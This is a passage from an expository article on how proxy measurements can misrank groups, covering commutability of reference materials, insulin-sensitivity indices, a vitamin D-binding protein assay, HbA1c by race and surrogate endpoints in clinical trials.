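Manufacturers calibrate their blood tests with a *reference material*, a prepared sample that contains a known amount of the substance being measured. This works only if the tests respond to the prepared sample as they do to patients' blood, a property called *commutability*. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that commutability means the same amount of the substance in the material and in routine samples produces the same response in different measuring systems. They add that it depends on the pair of methods being compared, so a material can be commutable for one pair and not for another.

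A reference material is not commutable if the offset, meaning the difference between two methods, is larger for one of two groups than for the other, where the groups are the material and patients' samples. Miller and colleagues give an example in which two methods differed by 18% on average across patients' samples. Three of five candidate materials counted as commutable because the methods differed by close enough to 18% on them, and the other two did not. If a laboratory adjusted both methods to agree on one of the other two materials, they would disagree on patients' samples.

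Material made in a laboratory is often the only kind available in quantity. For example, the World Health Organization's standard for tests of cytomegalovirus, a common virus, contains virus grown in tissue culture. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that this standard and a commercial preparation both behaved differently in whole blood because of the other substances there. Other studies had found calibration materials that were commutable between some pairs of laboratory methods but not others.

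A commutable material does not remove the sample-specific errors. JCTLM (2018), an international committee on the traceability of laboratory results, warns that calibrating every device to a common material is not enough to make their results equivalent, and that each device must also be selective enough for its medical use.

Nilsson and colleagues' test for whether a material is commutable also suits other groups. They first choose the largest difference in bias that would be medically acceptable, *C*. Then they estimate the difference between the material's bias and the patients' bias, with an uncertainty interval. The material passes if the whole interval lies between −*C* and *C*, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval includes −*C* or *C*, the result is inconclusive, so a material can't pass just because the study was small and imprecise.

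For the novels, a natural choice for *C* is the true gap of 2 thousand words, because a larger difference in offsets could reverse the order. Nilsson and colleagues recommend at least 30 patients' samples. With 30 hardbacks and 30 paperbacks, the typical estimate of the difference in offsets is 3.0, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.0. This is good evidence that the offsets differ, but the difference may be too small to reverse the order. With 150 of each, the interval runs from 2.1 to 3.9, all above *C*, so thickness fails the test.

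### What Rudvik and Månsson would add for insulin

The formulas for insulin sensitivity give values on different scales from the clamp, so the difference between the two values is not meaningful. Rudvik and Månsson therefore don't require agreement, but accept correlation as one part of validation and add four checks: repeatability (whether a measurement gives the same result under identical conditions), reproducibility (whether it gives the same result with different observers, times or laboratories), systematic bias, and the ability to distinguish groups such as healthy people and diabetics.

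They argue that bias, meaning a systematic difference from the clamp, does not matter if it is constant over the whole range of measurements. That is right if everyone has the same bias. They do not discuss a bias that is constant over the range but differs between two groups, which is the kind that reverses the order of the novels.

Their warning about falsely significant differences between groups concerns a bias that varies over the range. A linear stretch can't make a difference significant on its own, because it increases the scatter within each group and the gap between groups by the same factor, but a curved relationship can. For example, two publishers might have three novels each, measured by a proxy that equals the square of the word count divided by 50 (all in thousands). This proxy underestimates short books and overestimates long ones.

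| Publisher | Word counts | Average | Proxy values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 32, 50, 72 | 51.3 |
| Second | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 8, 50, 128 | 62.0 |

The proxy puts all six books in the right order and gives books of equal length equal values, regardless of publisher. The second publisher still gets a higher average, because its books vary more in length and the curve inflates the value of its longest one. A Spearman correlation of 1 therefore does not guarantee that a proxy will put averages in the right order.

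Comparing ranks would avoid the problem here, because the proxy and the word counts rank the books identically. Rudvik and Månsson mention this advantage for HOMA-IR and QUICKI, which are nonlinear conversions of each other. A test based on ranks gives the same result for both indices, while a test based on averages can find a significant difference between groups with only one of them. An offset would remain with either kind of test.

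### When the proxy shares an ingredient

A proxy can also relate to other variables differently than the reference measure does. Researchers looked for this in 147 postmenopausal women, most with normal glucose tolerance. Each woman had a clamp test and, on another day, a glucose tolerance test, in which she drank a sugar solution and gave blood samples over two hours. The researchers calculated several indices from these samples, and all of them correlated reasonably well with the clamp.

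They then took six other variables, including body mass index and fasting insulin, and compared how closely each one followed the clamp and how closely it followed each index. To do so, they fitted a line that predicted the variable from the clamp and measured the scatter around the line, and repeated this with the index in place of the clamp. Their *discrepancy index* is

$$D = \frac{\text{SD of the scatter around the index's line}}{\text{SD of the scatter around the clamp's line}} - 1$$

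If *D* is 0, the index has the same relationship with the variable as the clamp does. If *D* is negative, the index makes the relationship look stronger than it is, and if *D* is positive, weaker.

For fasting insulin, *D* was −0.5% for OGIS, an index calculated from the glucose tolerance test. It was −36% for the Matsuda index, which uses the same test, and −57% for a version of HOMA. The clamp's correlation with fasting insulin was −0.63. By regression, a *D* of −57% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.94, so a researcher who relied on HOMA would think insulin sensitivity and fasting insulin were almost the same thing.

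Among healthy people, HOMA mostly reflects fasting insulin, because its other component, fasting glucose, varies little. The researchers attribute the falsely tight relationships to shared measurements like this. The Matsuda index also includes fasting insulin, but combines it with other values from the glucose test. No index had a *D* of about zero for all six variables. OGIS came closest, failing only on fasting glucose, though one of the researchers had devised it. The researchers also warn that the ranking of the indices may depend on the sample.

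A shared input can also make a comparison of groups misleading. If two populations respond equally well to insulin and have the same fasting glucose, but one has 20% more fasting insulin for some other reason, its HOMA-IR will be 20% higher. HOMA-IR might still correlate well with the clamp within each population.

### Regression with a term for the group

When the proxy and the reference are on different scales, a researcher can look for offsets by predicting the reference from the proxy and letting each group have its own line:

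$$Y = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma G + \delta (S \times G)$$

*G* is 1 for hardbacks and 0 for paperbacks. If δ (here a coefficient, not Deming's ratio) is zero, the two lines are parallel and γ is the vertical gap between them. If γ is also zero, the lines coincide, and a given thickness predicts the same word count for both bindings. Measurement error alone can produce a gap, so a gap does not prove that there is an offset.

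This happens because an unusually thick book is probably thick partly through wide margins or large type. The best guess at its word count is therefore closer to the average of its own group than its thickness suggests. Hardbacks and paperbacks have different averages, so a hardback and a paperback with the same estimate from thickness get different best guesses, even if the boards add nothing. With λ for the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences in length (100/116, or 0.86), the paperbacks' line is above the hardbacks' by

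$$(1-\lambda)(\mu_P - \mu_H) + \lambda(b_H - b_P)$$

The first part comes from measurement error and the second from the offsets. The next table shows how they combine, in thousands of words.

| Hardbacks' offset | True means (hardback, paperback) | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 52 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 50, 52 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 40, 60 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 68.75, 50 | 0 |

In the original example, the error contributes only 0.28, and the offset is obvious. But if the paperbacks were really 20 thousand words longer and the boards added nothing, the gap would be 2.76, nearly the same as the gap the boards produced. In the last row, the two parts cancel, so the lines coincide and the offset goes unnoticed. A significance test can't separate the two parts. With about 1,400 novels of each kind, even the gap of 0.28 would be borderline significant.

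The gap still helps in guessing the length of a single book, because binding is related to length, but it isn't an estimate of the offset.

If the reference measure has very little error, reversing the regression to predict the proxy from the reference solves the problem. For the novels, this gives a gap of exactly 3 with the boards and 0 without them, however far apart the true averages are. If the two measures are in the same units, comparing the average difference between them in each group also works, even when both are noisy.

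Neither solution works for the insulin formulas, because the clamp has errors of its own and a different scale. A researcher could fit a Deming line to each group, using repeated measurements to estimate the errors. But repeats show only the errors that change from one measurement to the next. Someone who measured every novel twice would get almost the same thickness both times and conclude that thickness had no error, because the margins and type size would not have changed. In a master's thesis on comparing methods with repeated measurements, Manuilova found in simulations that two versions of Deming regression gave biased lines when the new method had strong errors that stayed the same across repeats. A model with a separate term for these errors gave proper results.

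## Three clinical measures that misjudged group differences

Three kinds of blood test show how offsets arise in practice: formulas for insulin sensitivity, an antibody test for the protein that carries vitamin D, and HbA1c, the standard test for monitoring diabetes. Researchers have compared each with a more direct measurement in Black and white Americans. These broad groups differ in ancestry, diet, income and medical care, so a gap between them can have many causes besides a faulty measurement.

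### Insulin formulas

The clamp measures the body's response to insulin directly. HOMA-IR is a reasonable guide to insulin resistance because the pancreas usually makes up for a weak response by releasing more insulin. People who respond poorly therefore tend to have high blood insulin even after an overnight fast.

*Homeostasis model assessment closely mirrors the glucose clamp technique* (2000) compared HOMA-IR with clamp-measured insulin sensitivity in 115 people with and without diabetes. The correlation was −0.82, negative because HOMA-IR rises as sensitivity falls. Across ten subgroups, defined by sex, age, weight, diabetes and blood pressure, the correlation ranged from −0.70 to −0.83. The researchers concluded that HOMA-IR was reliable enough for large population studies.

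As with the novels, correlations within groups can't show whether HOMA-IR has an offset. By the bound given earlier, even a pooled correlation of 0.82 guarantees the right order of two equal-sized groups only if they are at least about 1.4 SDs apart.

The correlations were much weaker, with absolute values from 0.38 to 0.51, in *Limitations in the use of indices using glucose and insulin levels*. This was the study of 240 people without diabetes in which six indices showed a false difference between African Americans and European Americans. The African American participants also had higher fasting insulin.

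The correlations dropped partly because the sample was narrower, since the 2000 study included people with diabetes. But the correlation among that study's nondiabetic participants was still −0.75, so the narrower sample can't explain the whole drop. Sobngwi, Kengne and colleagues (2014), in *Fasting insulin sensitivity indices are not better than routine clinical variables*, found an even weaker relationship in 87 Cameroonians without diabetes. HOMA-IR had a correlation of −0.30 with the clamp, compared with −0.43 for waist circumference. When the researchers divided people into thirds by insulin sensitivity, the fasting indices put between 27% and 51% of them in the right third, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

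In the study of 240 people, HOMA-IR did not correlate with the clamp among African American men. The Matsuda index did, and *Limitations in the use of indices using glucose and insulin levels* calls it reliable for studies that include African American men. But the Matsuda index was also one of the six that showed the false difference between the groups. Its correlation with the clamp is a reason to prefer it for ranking African American men among themselves, but does not justify using it to compare them with European Americans.

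### What fasting insulin measures

Blood insulin levels depend on how fast the pancreas releases insulin and how fast the body removes it. Slow removal can therefore raise a population's fasting insulin, and with it HOMA-IR, even if people's muscles respond normally to insulin.

In a randomized trial, the anti-inflammatory drug salsalate lowered both fasting glucose and fasting insulin in people with mildly abnormal glucose. The investigators did not report HOMA-IR, but it must have fallen too, because it is proportional to the product of those two values. That fall would have suggested that salsalate improved insulin sensitivity, but the clamp showed no change. The drug had also altered how fast the body removed insulin, so the same HOMA-IR could correspond to different levels of insulin sensitivity before and after treatment.

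The investigators suggested that salsalate might have reduced how much glucose the liver releases during a fast. This complicates the choice of reference, because insulin acts on the liver as well as on muscle. A clamp usually infuses enough insulin to shut off the liver's glucose output in people without diabetes, so it mainly measures muscle's response. HOMA-IR could be defended as a measure of the liver's response. African Americans' higher scores might then correctly indicate greater insulin resistance in the liver, even though they would be wrong about muscle.

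Researchers can test this defence by using labelled glucose to track how much glucose the liver releases at low doses of insulin. In 2013 no study seemed to have compared HOMA-IR with such measurements, so it was a guess.

### Clamp studies that disagree

Other researchers have used the clamp and found a difference between the groups. Fisher, Tay and colleagues tested 42 adults aged 19 to 45 (*Sex and race contribute to variation in mitochondrial function and insulin sensitivity*, 2021). Average insulin sensitivity was 3.9 in African American men and 6.9 in white men, and 5.7 in African American women and 9.0 in white women. Fasting glucose and fasting insulin did not differ significantly by race.

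This looks like the opposite error, with fasting values failing to reflect a real difference, but 42 people are too few to show that. Average fasting insulin was higher in the African Americans of both sexes. Among the men it was 13.9 against 5.7, but the African American men's SD was 21.4, so one or two extreme readings probably account for much of the gap. A larger study might have found a difference in fasting insulin too.

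Chance is a less likely explanation for the disagreement between the two clamp results. Fisher and colleagues found a gap of about 1.3 SDs, give or take 0.6. The earlier study found a gap near zero, with a margin of error of only about a quarter of an SD if its groups were of similar size. W. Timothy Garvey worked on both studies. The two studies may have sampled different kinds of people, and the 42 were the only ones among 113 recruits who had completed every test, including a muscle biopsy.

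They also reported different quantities. The study of 240 people used the rate at which the body took up glucose, *M*, per kilogram of lean mass. Fisher and colleagues divided that rate by the blood glucose level, *G*, and by the rise in insulin during the infusion, Δ*I*:

$$SI = \frac{M}{G \times \Delta I}$$

Suppose groups A and B both take up glucose at 10 mg per kilogram per minute, with blood glucose at 90. The same infusion raises insulin by 200 units in group A and by 250 in group B, which removes insulin more slowly. The two groups are equally sensitive to insulin by the first formula. The second formula gives 5.6 for A and 4.4 for B (in ten-thousandths), so B appears 20% less sensitive.

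Slow removal of insulin could therefore raise a group's HOMA-IR and lower its sensitivity on one version of the clamp but not the other. It probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the African Americans' index was about 40% lower, and slow removal alone would produce that gap only if their insulin rose about 70% more than the white participants'. Still, the clamp gives more than one measure of sensitivity, and a comparison of groups can depend on which one a researcher chooses.

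HOMA-IR may also have put African Americans and Mexican Americans in the wrong order. *Metabolomic profiling of glucose homeostasis in African Americans* (Okut, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 571 African Americans from 42 Los Angeles families with Mexican Americans from the same project. The African Americans were less sensitive to insulin by the reference measure, yet they had lower HOMA-IR, which should indicate greater sensitivity.

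That reference was an intravenous glucose test. Researchers injected glucose, took frequent blood samples, and estimated insulin sensitivity by fitting equations to the glucose and insulin curves. The estimate also depends on measured insulin. Without clamp results for the same people, either measure could be wrong. Okut and colleagues were studying other chemicals in the blood and mention the reversal only when describing their participants, so it is weaker evidence than a study designed to compare the two measures.

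### The vitamin D-binding protein

Doctors assess vitamin D by measuring 25-hydroxyvitamin D, the main form in the blood. *Vitamin D–Binding Protein and Vitamin D Status* (Powe, Evans and colleagues, 2013) reported average levels of 15.6 nanograms per millilitre in Black adults and 25.8 in white adults in Baltimore. Yet the Black participants had denser bones, which would be unexpected if they were short of a vitamin that bones need.

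Vitamin D-binding protein might explain this. Between 85% and 90% of the vitamin is attached to the protein, and cells may not be able to use the attached portion. A person with little of the protein could therefore have plenty of usable vitamin D despite a low total. Powe and colleagues measured the protein in 2,085 people and found an average of 168 micrograms per millilitre in the Black participants and 337 in the white participants.

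They then calculated bioavailable vitamin D, their term for the amount not attached to the protein, in 1,025 people who had inherited the same variant of the protein from both parents. Black participants had 2.9 nanograms per millilitre and white participants had 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large gap in total vitamin D seemed to be absent from bioavailable vitamin D. According to *Free 25-Hydroxyvitamin D* (Nielson, Jones and colleagues, 2016), the finding received wide attention and led to suggestions that vitamin D guidelines should differ by race.

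Henderson, Lutsey and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement by a Novel LC-MS/MS Methodology Reveals Similar Serum Concentrations*, measured the protein with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. They found averages of 266 in Black participants and 262 in white participants.

Henderson's group also ran the antibody test on samples from these people, who came from a different study and might have differed from the earlier population. Phinney and Kilpatrick (2026) report in *Advances in the measurement of vitamin D binding protein* that the antibody test again showed a significant difference between the two groups, while the mass spectrometer did not.

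### How the antibodies created the gap

The test in Baltimore used monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies that attach to the same spot on a protein. The binding protein has three common variants, Gc1f, Gc1s and Gc2. *Free 25-hydroxyvitamin-D concentrations are lower in children with renal transplant* explains that this spot is near the region where the variants differ and that the antibody binds poorly to Gc1f. Gc1f is the most common variant in people of African ancestry, so the test gave them low readings even when they had as much of the protein as anyone else.

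The Baltimore results already contained a sign of this. At one position in the gene, each copy of a version called T lowered the reading by about 189 micrograms per millilitre, in Black and white participants alike. T made up 83% of the copies in the Black participants and 42% in the white participants. Everyone has two copies, so the expected gap from this position is

$$2 \times (0.83 - 0.42) \times 189 \approx 155$$

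A second position in the gene adds about 19 in the same direction, for a total of 174. The actual gap was 169, so the frequencies of the variants account for all of it.

Powe and colleagues took the strong link with the gene to mean that some variants lower the amount of protein in the blood. A faulty antibody would explain their data equally well, because the readings would follow the gene in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers needed a test that didn't depend on the variable region.

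Nielson and colleagues used several tests on 1,020 older American men. The variants accounted for 83% of the variation in readings from the monoclonal test, but at most 16% with polyclonal tests, which use a mixture of antibodies that attach to different spots. The average monoclonal reading was 54% lower in African Americans than in white Americans, but the average polyclonal readings hardly differed between the two groups. A small comparison of men in The Gambia and Britain showed the same pattern.

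Readings varied by only about 7% from one run to the next, but this repeatability did not rule out the error with Gc1f. The error is specific to the sample, so it recurs each time the same sample is measured.

### How a false difference erased a real one

The error in the protein affected the calculation of usable vitamin D. The protein is far more abundant than the vitamin, so to a first approximation the free amount is the total divided by the protein and by a constant *K* for how tightly the two bind:

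$$\text{free} \approx \frac{\text{total}}{K \times \text{protein}}$$

If a test reports half as much protein as there is, the formula gives twice as much free vitamin D. The table applies the formula to the published averages, leaving out *K* and multiplying by 1,000 for readability. It mixes participants from two studies, so it shows the direction of the error but not its exact size.

| | Black participants | White participants |
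|---|---|---|
| Total vitamin D | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| Protein, monoclonal test | 168 | 337 |
| Total ÷ protein | 93 | 77 |
| Protein, mass spectrometry | 266 | 262 |
| Total ÷ protein | 59 | 98 |

The Black participants appear to have more free vitamin D with the monoclonal values, but they have about 40% less with mass spectrometry. The published calculation gave the groups nearly equal levels instead of reversing their order, partly because it used a different binding constant for each variant.

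The reversal did appear in the data of Nielson and colleagues. African Americans had a higher average free vitamin D than white Americans when the researchers calculated it from monoclonal readings, but a lower average when they used polyclonal readings or measured it directly. The monoclonal assay thus produced a false difference in the protein, and its readings erased or reversed a difference in free vitamin D.

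The Baltimore researchers had checked their calculated values against direct measurements and found high correlations, 0.81 among 32 people with two copies of Gc1f and 0.90 among 13 people with two copies of Gc1s. But the antibody's error depended on the variant, and each correlation came from people with the same variant, so an offset between the two groups would not have changed either correlation. Comparing the average error in the two groups would have been a better test.

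Polyclonal tests typically give readings 33% to 65% higher for the protein than mass spectrometry does, according to *Free 25-hydroxyvitamin-D concentrations are lower in children with renal transplant*. But the excess is similar for every variant, so it largely cancels out in a comparison of Black and white participants. Such a test would look poor on a difference plot against mass spectrometry, but it would rank the two groups correctly.

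### What remains uncertain about vitamin D

Few researchers now defend the monoclonal result. In their review, Phinney and Kilpatrick say that later studies with polyclonal antibodies have found no significant racial difference in levels of the protein. It is less certain whether Black Americans have less usable vitamin D.

Researchers compared 164 postmenopausal Black and white women, matched for age and weight. Total vitamin D was lower in the Black women (19.5 versus 26.9), but free vitamin D, measured directly, averaged 5.25 in both groups. Nielson and colleagues could not explain this result. If two groups have similar amounts of the binding protein and it binds equally well in both, the group with less total vitamin D should also have less free vitamin D.

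Berg (2015) tried another marker, the ratio of a breakdown product of vitamin D to vitamin D itself. The ratio averaged 11.9 in 212 Black participants and 12.5 in 164 white participants, which was not a significant difference, although total vitamin D differed as much as usual. Total vitamin D therefore appears to exaggerate the shortage in Black Americans if this ratio is the reference, but appears accurate if the reference is directly measured free vitamin D from the study of older men.

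The effects on the body are also inconclusive. In Baltimore, the Black participants had more parathyroid hormone, which usually indicates a shortage of vitamin D, but their bones were denser, which suggests the opposite. *Association of 25-hydroxyvitamin D with areal and volumetric measures* (Jemielita, Leonard and colleagues, 2015) found that free and bioavailable vitamin D, though more elaborate measures, were no better than total vitamin D as a guide to bone health.

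### HbA1c and average glucose

HbA1c is the percentage of hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. Red cells live for several months, so HbA1c reflects average blood glucose over roughly the last three months, and measuring it takes only one blood sample. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and to decide whether treatment is working.

Black Americans have higher HbA1c on average than white Americans, even after adjustment for glucose. Ferris, in *Black and White Differences in Hemoglobin A1c Levels*, describes a 2010 analysis of more than 3,500 people that found this gap at every level of glucose tolerance and found that it widened as tolerance worsened. The systematic review *Effect of ethnicity on HbA1c levels in individuals without diabetes* includes a study in which the gap remained after adjustment for glucose measured before and two hours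 after a sugary drink.

Adjusting for one morning's glucose readings can leave a gap between groups even where there is no offset, because those readings are a noisy measure of a person's average over three months. Measurement error left the same kind of gap in the example of the novels.

Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels*, reduced this problem by using sensors that record glucose continuously. At ten diabetes centres, 104 Black and 104 white people with type 1 diabetes wore the sensors for up to 12 weeks. According to ACP's *HbA1c levels may overestimate mean glucose in black type 1 diabetes patients* (2017), average HbA1c was 9.1% in the Black participants and 8.3% in the white participants, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. At the same average glucose, the gap was 0.4 points (confidence interval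 0.2 to 0.6).

About half of the difference in HbA1c was therefore an offset, and the other half reflected higher glucose. HbA1c put the groups in the right order but made the gap look too large. A health service that relied on it would overestimate how much worse its Black patients' blood sugar control was. A doctor who raised a patient's insulin dose because of an inflated HbA1c reading could cause dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycemia).

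The researchers also compared participants with the same HbA1c and found that the Black participants had significantly lower average glucose. This makes measurement error a less likely explanation. Error in the glucose records would tend to exaggerate the gap in HbA1c at a given glucose, because the Black participants had higher glucose overall. But random error in HbA1c would make the Black participants' glucose look higher at a given HbA1c, and it was lower. An offset between the groups is therefore the more natural explanation for both results.

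The offset may also grow with HbA1c. *Can HbA1c Alone Be Safely Used to Guide Insulin Therapy* compared young East Africans with type 1 diabetes with reference populations, mainly from the United States. At any given HbA1c above 7%, the East Africans had considerably lower average glucose. Together with the widening gap in the 2010 analysis, this suggests that the slope of the relationship between HbA1c and average glucose differs between groups. If so, subtracting a constant would give wrong values at one end of the range or the other.

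### Why a correction by race works poorly for patients

The average offset is 0.4 points, but HbA1c varies more than that among people of the same race with the same average glucose. With 104 people in each group, a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points among such people, some of it due to measurement error. On this rough calculation, race accounts for only about 7% of the variation in HbA1c that glucose leaves unexplained.

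If a clinic subtracted 0.4 points from every Black patient's HbA1c, the group's average would be comparable with the white patients' average. But if individual offsets are normally distributed, the correction would make the result less accurate for about four Black patients in ten, because their HbA1c was too high by less than 0.2 points or not too high at all.

medwireNews (2017) quotes the researchers' alternative, which is to learn each patient's own relationship between glucose and HbA1c. They suggest that patients wear a sensor at least once, preferably for 14 days, because the relationship is fairly stable in any one person. *Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose* tested a similar idea in young Ugandans with type 1 diabetes. The adjusted HbA1c had a correlation of 0.92 with average glucose, clearly better than the ordinary test. Even so, patients with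 the same adjusted value between 8.5% and 11% could have average glucose levels different enough to matter for treatment.

### Whether glucose is the right reference

Researchers have not established why HbA1c differs between people with the same glucose. Red cells may live longer in some people and so collect more glucose. To check, Bergenstal and colleagues measured glucose attached to proteins outside the red cells, using the glycated albumin and fructosamine tests. Neither test showed a significant racial difference at a given average glucose, which suggests the cause lies in the red cells or in hemoglobin.

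A substudy of GRADE, a trial of drugs for type 2 diabetes, provides contrary evidence. Mass General's *Relationship Between Average Glucose Levels and HbA1c Differs by Race/Ethnicity* compared glucose sensor readings with blood tests in 1,454 people. The relationship between glucose and both HbA1c and glycated albumin differed consistently between racial and ethnic groups.

This comparison looked at the groups' glucose levels at the same blood test result. Measurement error alone can produce a gap between groups in this kind of comparison, as it did for novels with equal offsets and different average lengths. So the albumin result is not conclusive evidence that glucose attaches to proteins differently in different groups.

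The cause matters because patients care more about their eyes, kidneys and nerves than about their average glucose. High glucose damages these organs, perhaps partly by sticking to proteins there. If some people's proteins pick up more glucose at the same average level, HbA1c might predict that damage better than average glucose does. HbA1c would then rank the groups correctly by risk, and average glucose would be the proxy with the offset. But if the difference comes only from the lifespan of red blood cells, it doesn't affect these organs, and average glucose is the better reference.

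### What to do when the reference is in doubt

When two measures show different gaps between two groups, we can't tell from the numbers alone which is wrong. Each observed gap is the true gap plus the difference between that measure's offsets for the two groups, so two measures give two equations with three unknowns. Each additional measure adds one equation and one unknown, so collecting more measures doesn't solve the problem without some assumption about their errors.

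The most useful assumption is that measures with different mechanisms are unlikely to have the same offset. Polyclonal antibodies and mass spectrometry detect the vitamin D-binding protein in different ways, so their agreement that the racial gap is small or absent is good evidence. Agreement between studies that use the same test is much weaker evidence. Nielson and colleagues list several earlier studies that used the same monoclonal antibody and got similar results, each repeating the same error.

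Sometimes an experiment can measure the offset without a trusted reference. Kilpatrick's group took binding protein from donors who each had only one variant, added it to pooled blood serum, and measured the mixtures by mass spectrometry. Phinney and Kilpatrick report that the results were similar whichever variant the group added. The monoclonal test needed this check, which requires no assumption about how much of the protein any population has.

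Two laboratories can also disagree without affecting a comparison of groups if each measures both groups. In the same review, two laboratories that measured one reference plasma by mass spectrometry got averages of 3.17 and 3.50 micromoles per kilogram. That difference, about 10%, is much larger than the gap of under 2% between Black and white participants in Henderson's study. If one laboratory had measured all the Black participants and the other all the white participants, the study could easily have found a false difference.

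Nobody can add a known amount of insulin resistance to a person, so the clamp needs a different approach. A single clamp supplies the numbers to calculate glucose uptake both with and without dividing by the rise in insulin, so researchers could report the group comparison both ways. If only one version shows a gap, the groups probably differ in how their bodies remove insulin. Measuring the liver's glucose output could show whether HOMA-IR reflects a real difference in the liver.

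Researchers can use diabetic complications, the outcome that matters to patients, to choose between HbA1c and average glucose. A comparison of complications in Black and white patients would be hard to interpret because the groups also differ in blood pressure and access to care. But most of the variation in HbA1c at a given glucose is within each group, so researchers can study patients of one race at a time. They could check whether, among patients with the same average glucose over several years, those with higher HbA1c develop more eye and kidney disease. The glucose records would have to be long and nearly complete, since otherwise HbA1c might predict disease only because it reflects glucose that the records missed. If HbA1c still predicted disease with good records, average glucose would not be a sufficient reference for judging which group is at greater risk.

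## When the groups are treatment arms: surrogate endpoints in trials

The populations in the blood-test studies differed before anyone measured them. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so the two arms start out alike on average. If an antibody test gives low readings for people with a certain gene variant, each arm has about the same share of them, and the errors cancel when the arms are compared. But the treatment can create its own offset, as salsalate did when it changed how fast the body removed insulin, which lowered fasting insulin without improving insulin sensitivity.

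Write α for the treatment's effect on the surrogate endpoint and β for its effect on the outcome that matters to patients. In the simplest case,

$$\beta = k\alpha + c$$

where *k* is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the surrogate, and *c* is everything the treatment does to the outcome by other routes. If *c* has the opposite sign to *k*α and is larger, the surrogate puts the two arms in the wrong order. Researchers can measure the offset between two populations in advance. But *c* belongs to the drug, so nobody knows its size until somebody has tested that drug against the outcome itself.

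### Heart-rhythm drugs that raised the death rate

People with ventricular arrhythmias, irregular beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, are almost four times as likely to die from heart problems. In the 1980s, three new drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed these beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had checked whether they prevented deaths (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*).

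The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared the drugs with placebo in people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. In the final count, 63 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 on the matching placebo. Sudden deaths, which doctors had hoped to prevent, made up 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

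Like the drugs in CAST, quinidine and milrinone improved a surrogate endpoint but increased deaths. Quinidine, a drug for another rhythm disorder, kept 50% of patients in normal rhythm for a year, compared with 25% of those who did not take it, but it raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%. Milrinone made failing hearts pump more blood and let patients exercise for longer, but in a trial large enough to compare death rates, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% of those on placebo.

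Cholesterol had a more mixed record. Across 50 trials of diets and drugs, treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A researcher who looked only at cholesterol would have approved all of these treatments.

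### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and DeMets sort the possible explanations into four causal diagrams. In one, the surrogate correlates with the disease but is not on the causal path to the outcome. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, but cleaning the fingers does not prevent cancer. In another, the disease affects the outcome through several paths and the treatment blocks only the one through the surrogate, so the surrogate makes the treatment look better than it is. A treatment may also work along a path that bypasses the surrogate, in which case a trial that measures only the surrogate will miss a real benefit.

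The remaining diagram shows a treatment that affects the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease, such as a toxic side effect. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most important of the four. They say they can only speculate about which diagram fits which drug, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands the disease or the drug's effects.

A surrogate can mislead even when it lies on the only path to the outcome and the treatment has no other effects. Measurement noise can make the benefit look smaller than it is. A change in the surrogate that is statistically significant but small, or that soon wears off, may not help patients.

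### The Prentice criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for calling something a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate has to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To satisfy the rule, he required that once you know a patient's surrogate value, the patient's treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. With *Z* for the arm,

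$$f(Y \mid S, Z) = f(Y \mid S)$$

where *f* is a probability distribution and the bar means "given". This is the *Prentice criterion*. In the linear equation above, it means that *c* is zero. For trials that follow patients until death, Prentice wrote it in terms of death rates: at every moment, the death rate among patients with the same surrogate history must be the same in both arms.

If the criterion holds, the treatment can reach the outcome only by changing the surrogate. A treatment that leaves the surrogate's distribution alone therefore has no effect on the outcome. With a yes-or-no surrogate, the criterion also guarantees the right order. Suppose that a fraction *q* of patients in each arm have the surrogate event, and that the risk of the outcome is *p*₁ with the event and *p*₀ without it. Then

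$$\beta = (p_1 - p_0)(q_{\text{treated}} - q_{\text{control}})$$

If the event raises the risk, the arm with more events has the worse outcome.

The guarantee is weaker for surrogates with more than two values. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an artificial example with a three-valued surrogate.

| Surrogate category | Risk of the outcome, both arms | Share of control arm | Share of treated arm |
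|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The treatment moves patients out of the middle category in both directions. It affects the surrogate, yet 56% of patients in each arm have the outcome. If the risk in the high category were 90% instead of 80%, the treated arm would do slightly worse than the control arm, with 61% having the outcome against 59%, although the average category would still be the same in both. As with the two publishers' novels, a curved relationship can make a difference in spread look like a difference in averages, or the reverse. Prentice has to assume that exact cancellation does not occur. He expects this assumption to be harmless in most cases, but asks researchers to justify it.

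Whether a measure meets the criterion depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Smoking records might work as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of lessons about smoking, but they would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

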